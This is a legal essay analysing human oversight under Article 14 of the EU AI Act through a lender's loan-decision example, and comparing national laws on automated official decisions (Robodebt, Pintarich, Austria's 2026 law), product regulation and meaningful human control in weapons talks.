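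Proportionality also does not excuse a lender that has no overseers. A system that issues 10,000 decisions a day without human approval has a high level of autonomy, so measures "commensurate" with that autonomy should be stronger. Griesel and Matschak add that companies have limited room to choose light measures, because the oversight rule covers only systems that are already high-risk.

### What the overseers must be able to do

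Paragraph 4 is more concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
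- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The lender's training team would do well on much of this list. Nobody understands the model's limits better, and the team's engineers can probably interpret an output more reliably than a loan officer. They could also switch the system off, if the lender has authorized them to and one of them is on duty.

The power to override is harder for them. The paragraph describes what overseers must be *able* to do and does not require them to look at every output. Wojdyło agrees that the Act contains no general duty to have a human in the loop. But an engineer who never learns that the nurse has applied cannot decide to set aside the refusal in her case. The ability to override is therefore of little use without a process that brings the right cases to a person's attention.

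In Wojdyło's view, how demanding that process must be depends on whether someone can undo the output. For example, a system might monitor several thousand students taking an exam and automatically remove anyone it suspects of cheating. No later review could give a removed student back the chance to sit the exam, so a person would have to examine each proposed removal, with enough time to think about it, before it took effect. Where people can reverse the output, Wojdyło thinks it would be enough to review selected cases afterwards, such as those that affected people challenge, and recommends periodic checks on a sample of the others.

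Wojdyło is also less strict about the power to stop the system, and does not rule out that general, high-level supervision could satisfy this requirement. That would follow if the requirement's purpose is to correct faulty operation in future rather than to catch each bad result. A team that watched error rates and could halt the system when they rose might then comply with this part of the list without reading individual files.

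On this reading, the lender would not need 208 officers. Because it can reopen a refusal, it could review only contested cases and a sample of the rest. But reopening a refusal may not undo the harm. By then, the nurse may have taken a more expensive loan, and an applicant who needed a deposit for a flat may have lost the flat. A cautious lender would hold back the refusals most likely to do lasting harm until a person had seen them.

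The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the lender adjust how closely people watch the system. In Wojdyło's reading, the lender must still keep actual human oversight, the ability to halt the system, and the possibility of preventing or reversing its unwanted effects. Wojdyło accepts that some high-volume systems may have to run more slowly to allow real oversight. Wojdyło, a lawyer, presents this as one possible interpretation, and no court has tested it.

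Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, groups the requirements of Article 14 around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), which describes Fink's chapter on the article and a podcast about it, she observes that a "human in the loop" can be an engineer at the training stage, a civil servant reviewing individual outputs, or someone who can press stop. This describes how people use the phrase and does not mean that each of these people satisfies Article 14.

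Fink's criteria still help show what the lender's team lacks. The team understands the model, but it has no authority over individual loans and works in a development office where nobody monitors current decisions. A hurried loan officer has formal authority but too little understanding or time to use it, which Fink describes as setting the human up for failure. In Fink's view, people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they can give an affected person the "ear" to which she is entitled. The lender could therefore leave accuracy mainly to its training team and give its officers time to listen to applicants.

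Markus Naarttijärvi, Therese Enarsson and Lena Enqvist began a project at Umeå University on decisions that humans and algorithms make together. Naarttijärvi remarked at the time that many legal uncertainties and risks remain even when such systems operate with some human control. According to Umeå University's *New project will analyse human and artificial decision making*, the three lawyers set out to clarify what human decision-makers in these systems are responsible for and how the systems affect their ability to judge independently. A lender that names an overseer has to deal with both issues, since the overseer needs to know which results she answers for and must be free to disagree with the system.

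### How the Act regulates training separately

Other parts of the Act already regulate training in detail, so Article 14 would add little if careful training alone could satisfy it.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, which includes testing, throughout the system's life. Article 10 requires the provider to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to examine them for bias. If the lender's old loan records contain hardly any people who took parental leave, it has to address Article 10 first. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing and data management. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about how the system performs after release.

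Europe's standards bodies also treat these subjects separately. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists standards under development for risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness, each tied to its own article of the Act. The risk management draft sets out methods for judging whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Quality management has a separate draft standard. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, according to the listing for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But following the quality management standard would not create a presumption that a company meets the human oversight requirements.

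The lender could correctly object that one activity can sometimes satisfy two duties. When its team studies last month's refusals, it is doing the monitoring that Article 72 requires, and it may also be detecting anomalies as Article 14 requires. This kind of continuing work on training can also pass Baum and Laux's three-part test for anticipatory oversight. But the overlap covers only monitoring, so the lender would still have to show who can override a result and who can stop the system.

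Training records are also useful to overseers. A loan officer can't understand the system's limits unless someone tells her that it performs worse on applicants with irregular incomes, which the training team will have found during testing. The test report can therefore be both evidence that the lender met its duty to test and part of the officer's briefing. It becomes evidence of oversight only once it reaches someone who can act on it while the system is in use.

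The separation is even clearer for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that companies adapt to many tasks. If the lender built its system on one, the company that trained the model would owe no Article 14 duty for the model itself because, as Wojdyło notes, Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and not to models. That company would have other duties, including transparency and, for the largest models, managing systemic risk. The 2026 amendment did not delay these duties.

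The code of practice for these models also uses "oversight", but in a different sense. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. These people supervise how the model's developer handles systemic risk. They will not know about the nurse's case, and the lender cannot present them as the overseers of its loan system.

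### Two people for every biometric match

Paragraph 5 does require review of individual outputs in remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer must not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

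Suppose an operator lawfully scans 50,000 visitors and the system reports 12 matches. To act on all 12, the operator's staff must carry out at least 24 checks, two for each match. They need not check the other 49,988 faces, because the duty covers only identifications that the operator acts on. The duty applies however accurate the system is, so evidence that only one match in a million is wrong would not let the operator skip a check.

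The double check is not required for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may therefore work under a looser rule than a private company, depending on the country.

A lender can find some support in paragraph 5 for the view that nobody has to confirm each credit result. The paragraph requires a double check for biometric matches but not for credit, and legislators would have had much less reason to add this rule if paragraph 4 already obliged someone to validate every output. But the double check comes "in addition" to the ordinary measures, so the lender must still take those.

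The Act also requires human involvement outside biometrics. Wojdyło points to Article 5, which prohibits certain systems that predict from a person's profile whether they will commit a crime, but allows AI to support a human assessment. A person must take an active part in that assessment, so no amount of work on the model would make a fully automatic version lawful.

### The deployer's own duty

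Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and activities when it carries out the measures the provider has indicated.

Wojdyło argues that the Act requires deployers to oversee their systems, although no sentence in it plainly says so. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible, and Article 26 could mean only that a deployer must pick suitable people if it chooses to oversee. Wojdyło rejects this reading because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and a deployer that must follow the instructions must therefore apply those measures. Certain deployers must also describe how they implement human oversight when they assess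 the system's impact on fundamental rights, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. This argument is convincing, mainly because a company could otherwise buy a system designed for oversight and assign nobody to oversee it.

A lender that built its own system has both sets of duties, so its training team could in principle supply some of the overseers. A lender that bought its system never saw the training data, did not choose the objective, and perhaps could not get the vendor to change either. It must still put capable people in charge of the system, however carefully the vendor trained it. The Act does not expressly require those people to be employees, so the lender might hire the vendor's engineers. But they would need authority over the lender's decisions, which few lenders would want to give to a supplier.

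A buyer should therefore find out before signing what its staff will be able to see and do. If the system delivers only "approve" or "refuse", with no reasons and no way to record a different result, the lender will struggle to make its officers effective overseers, however well it trains them. The vendor also has a problem, because the Act required it to build a system that such people could oversee.

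A buyer that wants more control over training may take on many more legal duties than it expects. Under Article 25, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission specifically mentions general-purpose systems in its draft guidelines. A lender that used a general chatbot to decide loan applications could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the resulting duties on data, testing and oversight. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this happens.

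### Who has to counter automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, such as the loan officer reviewing recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this as a mismatch. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the officer's workload, training, working conditions and accountability for results, all of which psychological research treats as causes of the bias.

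They therefore argue that the deployer should share the duty. Article 26 requires "competence, training and authority", and they think those words can plausibly be read in light of Article 14, so that a deployer must address automation bias as far as it controls the causes. They also argue that putting a warning in the manual, the easiest way for a provider to comply, is not enough. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and a provider that never finds out whether its warnings work cannot know whether the oversight is effective.

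In a fully automatic loan system, this bias can arise when the nurse contests her refusal. This part of the article refers "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions, and no officer reads a recommendation if the refusal goes straight to the applicant. But the officer who reviews the contested refusal will see in her file that an expensive system has already refused her, and may find it hard to disagree.

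The training team could help the officer by building an interface that hides the system's answer until she has noted her own view, or that shows her which facts counted most. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, suggests a "forced error" mode in its guide to human oversight. The provider builds a function that produces deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it in a test environment to see whether its staff notice. In the agency's example, a system that helps to award social aid proposes an amount that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot and correct the mistake. If the lender planted 40 wrong refusals among an officer's test files and she corrected only 8, the lender would know that her review needs to improve before any applicant depends on it.

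Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the opposite error. A provider that fears a fine might design its system in a way that makes overseers doubt it too much. The deployer's staff would then overturn some correct decisions, which would harm the deployer and some applicants.

Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. If the lender's logs show that officers closed most contested files in fifteen seconds, its training records will be of little help.

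Even a perfectly attentive overseer needs to know what counts as a wrong result, and the provider's specification does not always settle this. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider specifies that its system treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure. The deployer's overseer may reasonably disagree, since the numbers selected differ by only one person.

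The overseer is not bound by the provider's fairness threshold, whether or not the model meets it. Article 14 makes her responsible for risks to fundamental rights, so she has to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and has relied less on statistics. She could still be right to object to a result even if the lender's team had written a precise and sensible threshold into its specification and trained the model until it passed. Judging overseers only by how often they agree with the threshold would discourage the independent judgment that the law is meant to ensure.

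### What the Spanish agency and the draft standard add

AESIA is stricter about individual review than Wojdyło. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act and giving people the chance to reverse the result later, because the damage to someone's rights may be hard to undo. Its guide also covers much that happens before release. AESIA recommends a governance procedure that runs from the first concept of a system to its use, and it expects overseers to have access to information about risk management, data and accuracy.

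In the agency's aid example, a public official reviews each family's application and sets the amount it receives. The agency thinks this suits the system partly because the decisions are not urgent. Loan decisions rarely need to be made within seconds either, so a lender that followed the guide closely would have trouble defending instant refusals and would again need its 208 officers.

The guide is not binding, and on this point it goes further than the text of the Act. It does not explain why paragraph 5 singles out biometric matches for individual confirmation if nearly every high-risk system should have such confirmation. Still, a lender operating in Spain should take the agency's view seriously. If the lender reviews only some refusals, it should record why the others are easy enough to reverse. The agency has said it will update the guide to reflect the 2026 amendment and the standards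 as they develop.

prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on human oversight, will matter most. The guide still refers to an older plan that combined oversight with logging and transparency in Part 1 of the series. The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1 now covers only logging. Oversight has its own Part 3, which is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 3 is not specific to any sector.

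DIN, the German standards body, published the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. It sells the full text, but the table of contents is public. The headings divide oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time within which people must react, testing for automation bias, and functions that let an overseer disregard, override or reverse an output. One clause concerns the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

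Judging by their names, all three categories concern a system that is already producing outputs. The headings don't show whether controls from the training stage can make up for missing intervention, and the existence of a clause on infeasibility doesn't mean that they can. The lender would have to read the full text to learn when retrospective review is enough, or what it must do if nobody can intervene in real time.

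The lender can, for example, work on reaction time before the standard is final. Suppose it sets an alert for a sudden rise in refusals among people whose income has temporarily fallen, and the system refuses 300 applicants an hour. If someone needs two hours to see the alert, investigate and pause the system, 600 refusals will have gone out, including those of the people the alert was meant to protect. If the lender holds refusals until the evening, the same person can stop all of them before they go out. The training team is well placed to design the alert and to judge whether the rise is an error. For the alert to work as oversight, the lender has to put a member of that team on duty with the authority to pause the system, and an officer has to be able to change the results.

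Even a final standard would not settle what Article 14 requires. Following the standard would create a presumption of compliance only after the EU cited it in the Official Journal, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

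## Finding laws that accept control over the program instead of the decision

Article 14 of the AI Act still requires the lender to have people who can step in while its system runs. Some legislatures have asked for less. They let a public authority issue a decision no official has seen, as long as somebody controls the program that produced it. Others let a machine drive a car or read a scan without a person watching each step. None of these laws covers a private lender, but they show what legislators wanted in return for less human involvement, and a training team could supply much of it.

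### An officer responsible for the computer

The United Kingdom has had such a law since the 1990s. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows either an officer of the Secretary of State or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make decisions on benefits. The section covers universal credit, the main working-age benefit, and was still in force in August 2026. It also lets a contractor's computer make decisions that the contractor could make itself.

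The officer answers for the computer's operation and need not know that a particular claimant exists, so one officer could be responsible for a million decisions. The section does not require the officer to test or understand the program. Claimants have to rely on their ordinary right to ask the department to reconsider and then to appeal to a tribunal.

"Good decision making", an article in the English barristers' magazine *Counsel*, points out that Parliament passed the section long before language models came into common use. It also warns that without human oversight an automated system may unlawfully fetter a discretion, that is, apply a fixed rule where an official ought to keep an open mind. So permission to use a computer doesn't settle which judgments the computer may make.

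According to LSJ's *Computer says no*, Parliament added a similar provision, section 495A, to Australia's Migration Act in 2001. The minister may arrange for computer programs to make visa decisions "under the Minister's control", and the Act then treats the result as the minister's own decision. The government cited this section in the Australian Parliament's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) as its authority for SkillSelect, an online system for inviting skilled workers to apply for visas. A parallel provision in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* lets programs act for the minister while the head of the department, rather than the minister, controls them.

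Section 495A does not define control, which could mean a team that tests every release or a signature on a contract. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reported that an Australian parliamentary committee, worried about plans for more automation, asked the home affairs minister to rule out fully automating discretionary decisions. The committee shared the concern about fettering, that a program would inflexibly apply preset criteria to cases that each deserved a decision on their merits.

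An agency that automates without a provision like section 495A has a more basic problem, because a court may find that it has not decided anything. The Federal Court of Australia found this in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office later said it had not yet decided whether to waive the interest, and refused to waive more than a small part.

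Two of the three judges thought Pintarich had read the letter correctly, but he still lost. In their view, an official decides to waive interest only by going through a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and then expressing that conclusion outwardly, and the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear an appeal, according to *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018).

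The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the requirement of a mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past". Kerr noted that departments already made decisions in bulk by computer, and that people got involved only if somebody asked for a review. Kerr also thought it unfair that an agency could disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. The article *Deliberation and automation* likewise argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

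*Pintarich* concerned a badly chosen template, not a program that decides cases, so it is uncertain how widely the ruling applies. But a training team could not easily satisfy the majority's test, because a team writing a specification reaches conclusions about categories of people and not about a particular applicant. Pintarich lost because no human had thought about his request, so requiring human thought does not always protect the individual.

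### How control over a program failed

Australia also has the best-known example of a government that controlled its program and still did great harm with it. From 2015 until November 2019, it ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Australian social security law has its own provision for computer programs under the control of the head of the department, so the problem was not that automation lacked a legal basis.

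The program compared the fortnightly income people had reported to the benefits agency with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, it spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a nurse earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then took unpaid leave and claimed benefits for the other half, and reported everything correctly. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would treat her as having A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. It would then calculate a debt that she would have to disprove, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

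Testing the program against its specification would not have exposed this fault, because the program did what the specification required and the specification was itself unlawful. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. Officials already had the authority to change the program and had been advised to, so more formal control over it would not have helped.

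Individual cases revealed the fault. People complained that they did not owe the money, and in 2017 tribunal members who examined particular debts began to find that averaging did not prove them. The department did not appeal these rulings or stop the program, and each ruling bound it only in the case at hand. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, after Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

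If a company wants to rely on control over its model, somebody other than the model's owners has to check the specification against the law, since the owners' tests will only confirm that the model does what they intended. A successful challenge also has to lead to a change in the program. If the department had been obliged to review its method after losing, say, five similar cases, it might have stopped in 2017. The Migration Act shows how easily drafters can overlook a program that works as intended but misapplies the law. Section 495B lets the minister replace a computer's decision with a more favourable one if the program "was not functioning correctly", but Robodebt's program functioned exactly as its designers intended.

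### Writing the rules before the cases arrive

German law reduces this risk by limiting what officials may automate. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague condition is met, as when an examiner grades an essay. A typical authorisation, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets broadcasters issue notices about the household broadcasting fee automatically, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment.

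Where the law allows only one correct answer, an official who reviews each notice can do little more than check the arithmetic. A trained model also adds little, because a program that applies the fee schedule will get every fee right if its inputs are right, and a model trained on old notices can at best match it. A trained model would be more useful for establishing the facts, for instance by reading a scanned document, but its mistakes would then carry over into an otherwise correct calculation.

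Germany also lets people take their case out of the automatic process. Under section 155(4) of the tax code, the tax office may automate an assessment unless there is reason for an official to handle it, and an entry in the free-text field of the tax return counts as a reason. *Germany* (2026), a scholarly report on automated administration, treats section 155(4) as using the same concept as section 35a. The drafters accepted that they could not foresee every unusual circumstance, so they let taxpayers point one out before the decision. The lender could easily do the same. A box on the form marked "anything we should know about your income?" would have let the nurse mention her leave, and the lender could send every form with an entry in the box to an officer.

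Finland has come closest to defining what control over a program involves. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to decide matters automatically using processing rules that people have written in advance from the applicable law. The matter must not require case-by-case judgment unless an official has already made that judgment. The authority must document the rules, check their quality, monitor the system for errors and formally decide to put it into use. A person who is unhappy with the result can generally ask the authority to correct it, free of charge, and an official must handle the request.

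This comes very close to accepting oversight of a specification in place of oversight of decisions, but it excludes trained models because nobody writes a neural network's rules in advance. People write its objective and choose its data, and training produces millions of numbers that no one can read as rules. The lender might specify that a temporary fall in income should count for little, but the trained model, not the specification, decides the nurse's application.

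In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed public authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm, must not use sensitive data, and must let them seek a review that does not rest on the algorithm alone. It must also have enough command of the algorithm and its changes to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to the person concerned. The Council therefore held that an authority could not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the authority.

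This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, though people often cite it as one. A model that the lender's team trains, tests and then freezes does not revise its own rules while it runs. If the team retrains it every month and somebody approves each new version, there is still control and validation. The duty to explain is the greater obstacle, since the Council required a detailed account of how the algorithm treated an individual.

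### Austria's conditions for trained models

Austria has gone further than any of these countries in working out what control over a trained model would involve. On 23 September 2026, the lower house of its parliament adopted a general law on automated official decisions (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026). Three parties voted for it and two against (Cornelißen, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, 2026), and the upper house's consent seemed a formality. The law takes effect at the end of the day the government promulgates it, so anyone relying on it will need to check the final text.

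Until this change, a human official had to approve every written decision, although the constitution never required it. Austria's Constitutional Court ruled in 1987 that the authority named on a decision must be able to exert a determining influence on the process that produced it, but that a valid decision need not be traceable to any particular person's mental process. The latter point is almost the opposite of what the majority held in *Pintarich*.

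The government's bill, the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert werden*, turned "determining influence" into a legal test. A regulation must first designate the type of case as suitable for automation. The authority must then have at least:

- a system that is technically traceable to a sufficient degree
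- a documented test phase, which a competent authority carried out before the system went into use
- the ability to intervene in the process
- continuing checks that ensure the decisions are lawful.

The Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) apply these conditions differently to rule-based programs and to machine learning. For a rule-based program, approval by one official, such as the head of the authority, can be enough. The rules determine the result in every case, so an official who approves them has in effect willed each result. Under the notes, this reasoning does not extend to machine learning, because often nobody can predict or retrace how the system reaches a result, and factors with no basis in the law may influence it unnoticed. The authority must therefore also be able to trace the training data, and it needs the documented test phase before it can be confident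 that the results follow the law and do not discriminate. As a rule, the system must not keep changing how it produces results on its own. If the authority adapts it to a new law or court ruling, an official must approve it again and the authority must run another test phase.

A legislature has accepted that people can control a learned system by examining its data, testing it, approving a version and freezing it. Most of these steps are training oversight. The legislature even allows some discretion, if the authority can decide in advance how to exercise it.

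But to do this, the drafters had to relax the idea of traceability. In the notes, they ask for enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results, given the current state of research on explaining such models, and admit that a stricter reading would make machine learning practically impossible to use. A forecast that 99.8 per cent of results will be lawful is useful, but it doesn't settle the result in each case, and the Constitutional Court's earlier rulings concerned programs that fully determined each result in advance. It is unclear whether the court will accept a forecast as determining influence.

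The digital rights group epicenter.works argues in its *Beilage Offener Brief* that the bill doesn't account enough for how language models differ from rule-based systems, and that it lets ministries choose which areas to automate without excluding any that are sensitive for fundamental rights. The Austrian bar association, ÖRAK, objected to an earlier draft because it attributed decisions only to "the authority". The association argued that a human must bear final responsibility even if no human approves the decision.

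The law also gives anyone who receives an automated decision two weeks to object, without having to give a reason. An objection cancels the decision, whether or not it was correct, and a human official must make a new one. The Austrian Parliament's notes on the March draft (*Erläuterungen*) also described a right to opt out at the start of the procedure. The June bill dropped that right, so people can object only after an automated decision has been made.

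### Approving a machine instead of watching it

Product law, by contrast, has long relied on testing a product before sale. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act therefore defines self-driving partly by the absence of a human overseer, an absence that would breach Article 14 of the AI Act.

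Other safeguards replace the overseer. The vehicle needs authorisation from the government, which must first be satisfied that it can travel safely and legally. The safety principles used to assess this must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Every authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", generally its manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how it drives and must be of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job. The person in the driving seat is not guilty of an offence for how the vehicle drives itself. Inspectors investigate incidents, and ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government has planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

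Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, a driverless vehicle needs an operating permit and may travel only in an area that the authorities have approved. It must also have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch it off remotely and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes when it cannot continue within its normal rules. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time, because the vehicle must detect when it reaches its limits, alert the supervisor and bring itself to a safe stop. The supervisor is a human on the loop, but their usefulness depends on how well engineers trained and tested the vehicle to detect when it is in difficulty.

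Neither country's approach deals with a model that changes often. In the US, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, the power in 2022 to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, assesses their risks, and explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

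Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might require each version to find at least 95 per cent of bleeds in a fixed set of 2,000 scans, with no fall of more than one percentage point for any make of scanner. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that finds 96 per cent overall but drops three points on one make. The regulator has approved the process for making versions, but won't see most of the versions.

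The lender could organise its monthly retraining this way, with limits on wrongful refusals for people returning from leave. But the lender would not need a regulator's prior approval, which is what stops a company from setting itself an easy test under the FDA's scheme.

European medicines regulators have been more cautious. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its rules on manufacturing medicines. For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft accepts only models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models from these uses. The draft requires a manufacturer to define the intended use, test the model on data that was not used to train it, and require the model to do at least as well as the process it replaces.

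The draft also covers manufacturers that test a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision. They must train that operator and monitor the operator's performance, as they would for any manual process. This treats the operator as a part of the system that can fail, which is more realistic than the approach in most oversight laws.

### What the laws have in common

Five conditions recur in these laws, though not every law contains all of them:

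1. Express legal authority to act without a person in each decision.
2. Behaviour that people have fixed or validated in advance.
3. An identified party who answers for the system.
4. Monitoring once the system is in use.
5. A way for affected people to challenge the result and reach a person.

Product law mostly lacks the fifth condition in this form. A pedestrian injured by an automated car can claim compensation, but there is no decision about her for an official to reconsider. Arguments about dignity and being heard hardly arise when a car brakes too late, because braking doesn't involve judging what anyone is entitled to. The lender's system is much more like a benefits office than a car, which is one reason to be cautious about borrowing from product law.

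**Legal authority** depends on the statute, and its wording can rule out a neural network. The British and Australian provisions refer only to computers and programs, which would include a neural network. Finland requires rules written by people, which would exclude one. Germany excludes discretionary decisions, which leaves little use for a network. Austria's law allows one under certain conditions. A private lender has no comparable statute and must rely on the exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR.

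A neural network can meet the second condition if "fixed" only means that it doesn't change. If engineers freeze its weights, remove any randomness from the output and keep the same software, the same application will always get the same answer. A lender that calls a language model over the internet may not be able to promise this, because the supplier can replace the model. But legislators who wanted fixed behaviour usually also wanted people to know the answer in advance. An official can tell what a household will owe by reading a fee schedule, but would have to run a neural network on the case to learn its answer.

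Validation has to fill that gap, but it gives only statistical assurance. If testers run 3,000 representative files and find no unlawful result, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At 10,000 decisions a day, a rate just below that would still produce nearly ten unlawful results a day. Whether training can make a network's behaviour reliable enough is an empirical question, but no test of this kind will give the certainty that let the Austrian courts treat each output of a program as the authority's own will.

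Naming a responsible party is easy for any technology, but making that responsibility effective is harder, as Robodebt showed. The UK's rules for vehicles do this best, because they require the company to have the money and competence to meet its obligations, and it can lose its authorisation if it does not. A lender that bought its model could name its chief risk officer as the responsible party, but she could not order the vendor to retrain the model unless the contract gave her that right.

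**Monitoring** a network is no harder than monitoring any other program, provided that mistakes become visible. People notice when a car crashes, and a later operation or scan may show that software missed a bleed. But a lender has no repayment history for the people it refused, so it would have to look for wrongful refusals. For example, it could have officers decide a random sample of refusals again without seeing the model's answer, or lend small amounts to some applicants just below the cut-off. Otherwise, its figures could look excellent while it kept refusing people like the nurse.

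The laws on official decisions keep most of their human involvement for challenges. They remove the official from ordinary cases but promise one to anyone who objects. Using a neural network does not prevent this, because the official can set its answer aside and start again. The network matters more for the explanation a person needs in order to object sensibly. Telling the nurse that a steady income would have changed her result might satisfy the GDPR, but it does not meet the French Council's requirement for a detailed account of how the algorithm works.

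The Austrian remedy also works better against charges than against refusals. An objection to an automated fee notice cancels the fee at once, but an objection to an automated refusal of a grant cancels the refusal and leaves the application undecided. A lender that copied the rule would also need to have an officer decide the nurse's application quickly, because cancelling the refusal would not get her the loan.

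## Applying meaningful human control, in weapons rules and in theory

Since 2013, governments have argued over whether people have "meaningful human control" over a weapon if they designed, tested and deployed it but did not choose the particular target it hit. The phrase has since spread to writing about civilian AI, where it can be mistaken for a legal test that lenders must meet. No weapons rule applies to loans, but states have had to spell out what they would accept as control exercised in advance, and philosophers have turned the phrase into two conditions that the lender can apply to its own model.

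### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that control would consist of. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

Writing for the group in 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two cases that hardly anyone accepts. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, without understanding the situation. Meaningful control therefore had to involve more than a person pressing a button. They thought it depended on predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance for timely judgement and intervention, and accountability. Developers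 do most of the work of making the technology predictable and reliable, so early supporters of the standard already counted some of what happens before use, though they did not think it was enough without an informed user.

The main talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, met from 2014 to 2016, and then set up a formal expert group.

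States disagreed about both "meaningful" and "control". "Meaningful" sets no threshold, so two governments could accept the phrase and mean very different things by it. American officials thought "control" implied that someone had to steer or supervise the weapon all the way to its target, which nobody does with many of the guided missiles already in service. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control matters, but that each state should decide what form it takes (an automatic transcript is on the page for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). A rule that left this decision to each state would commit Russia to very little.

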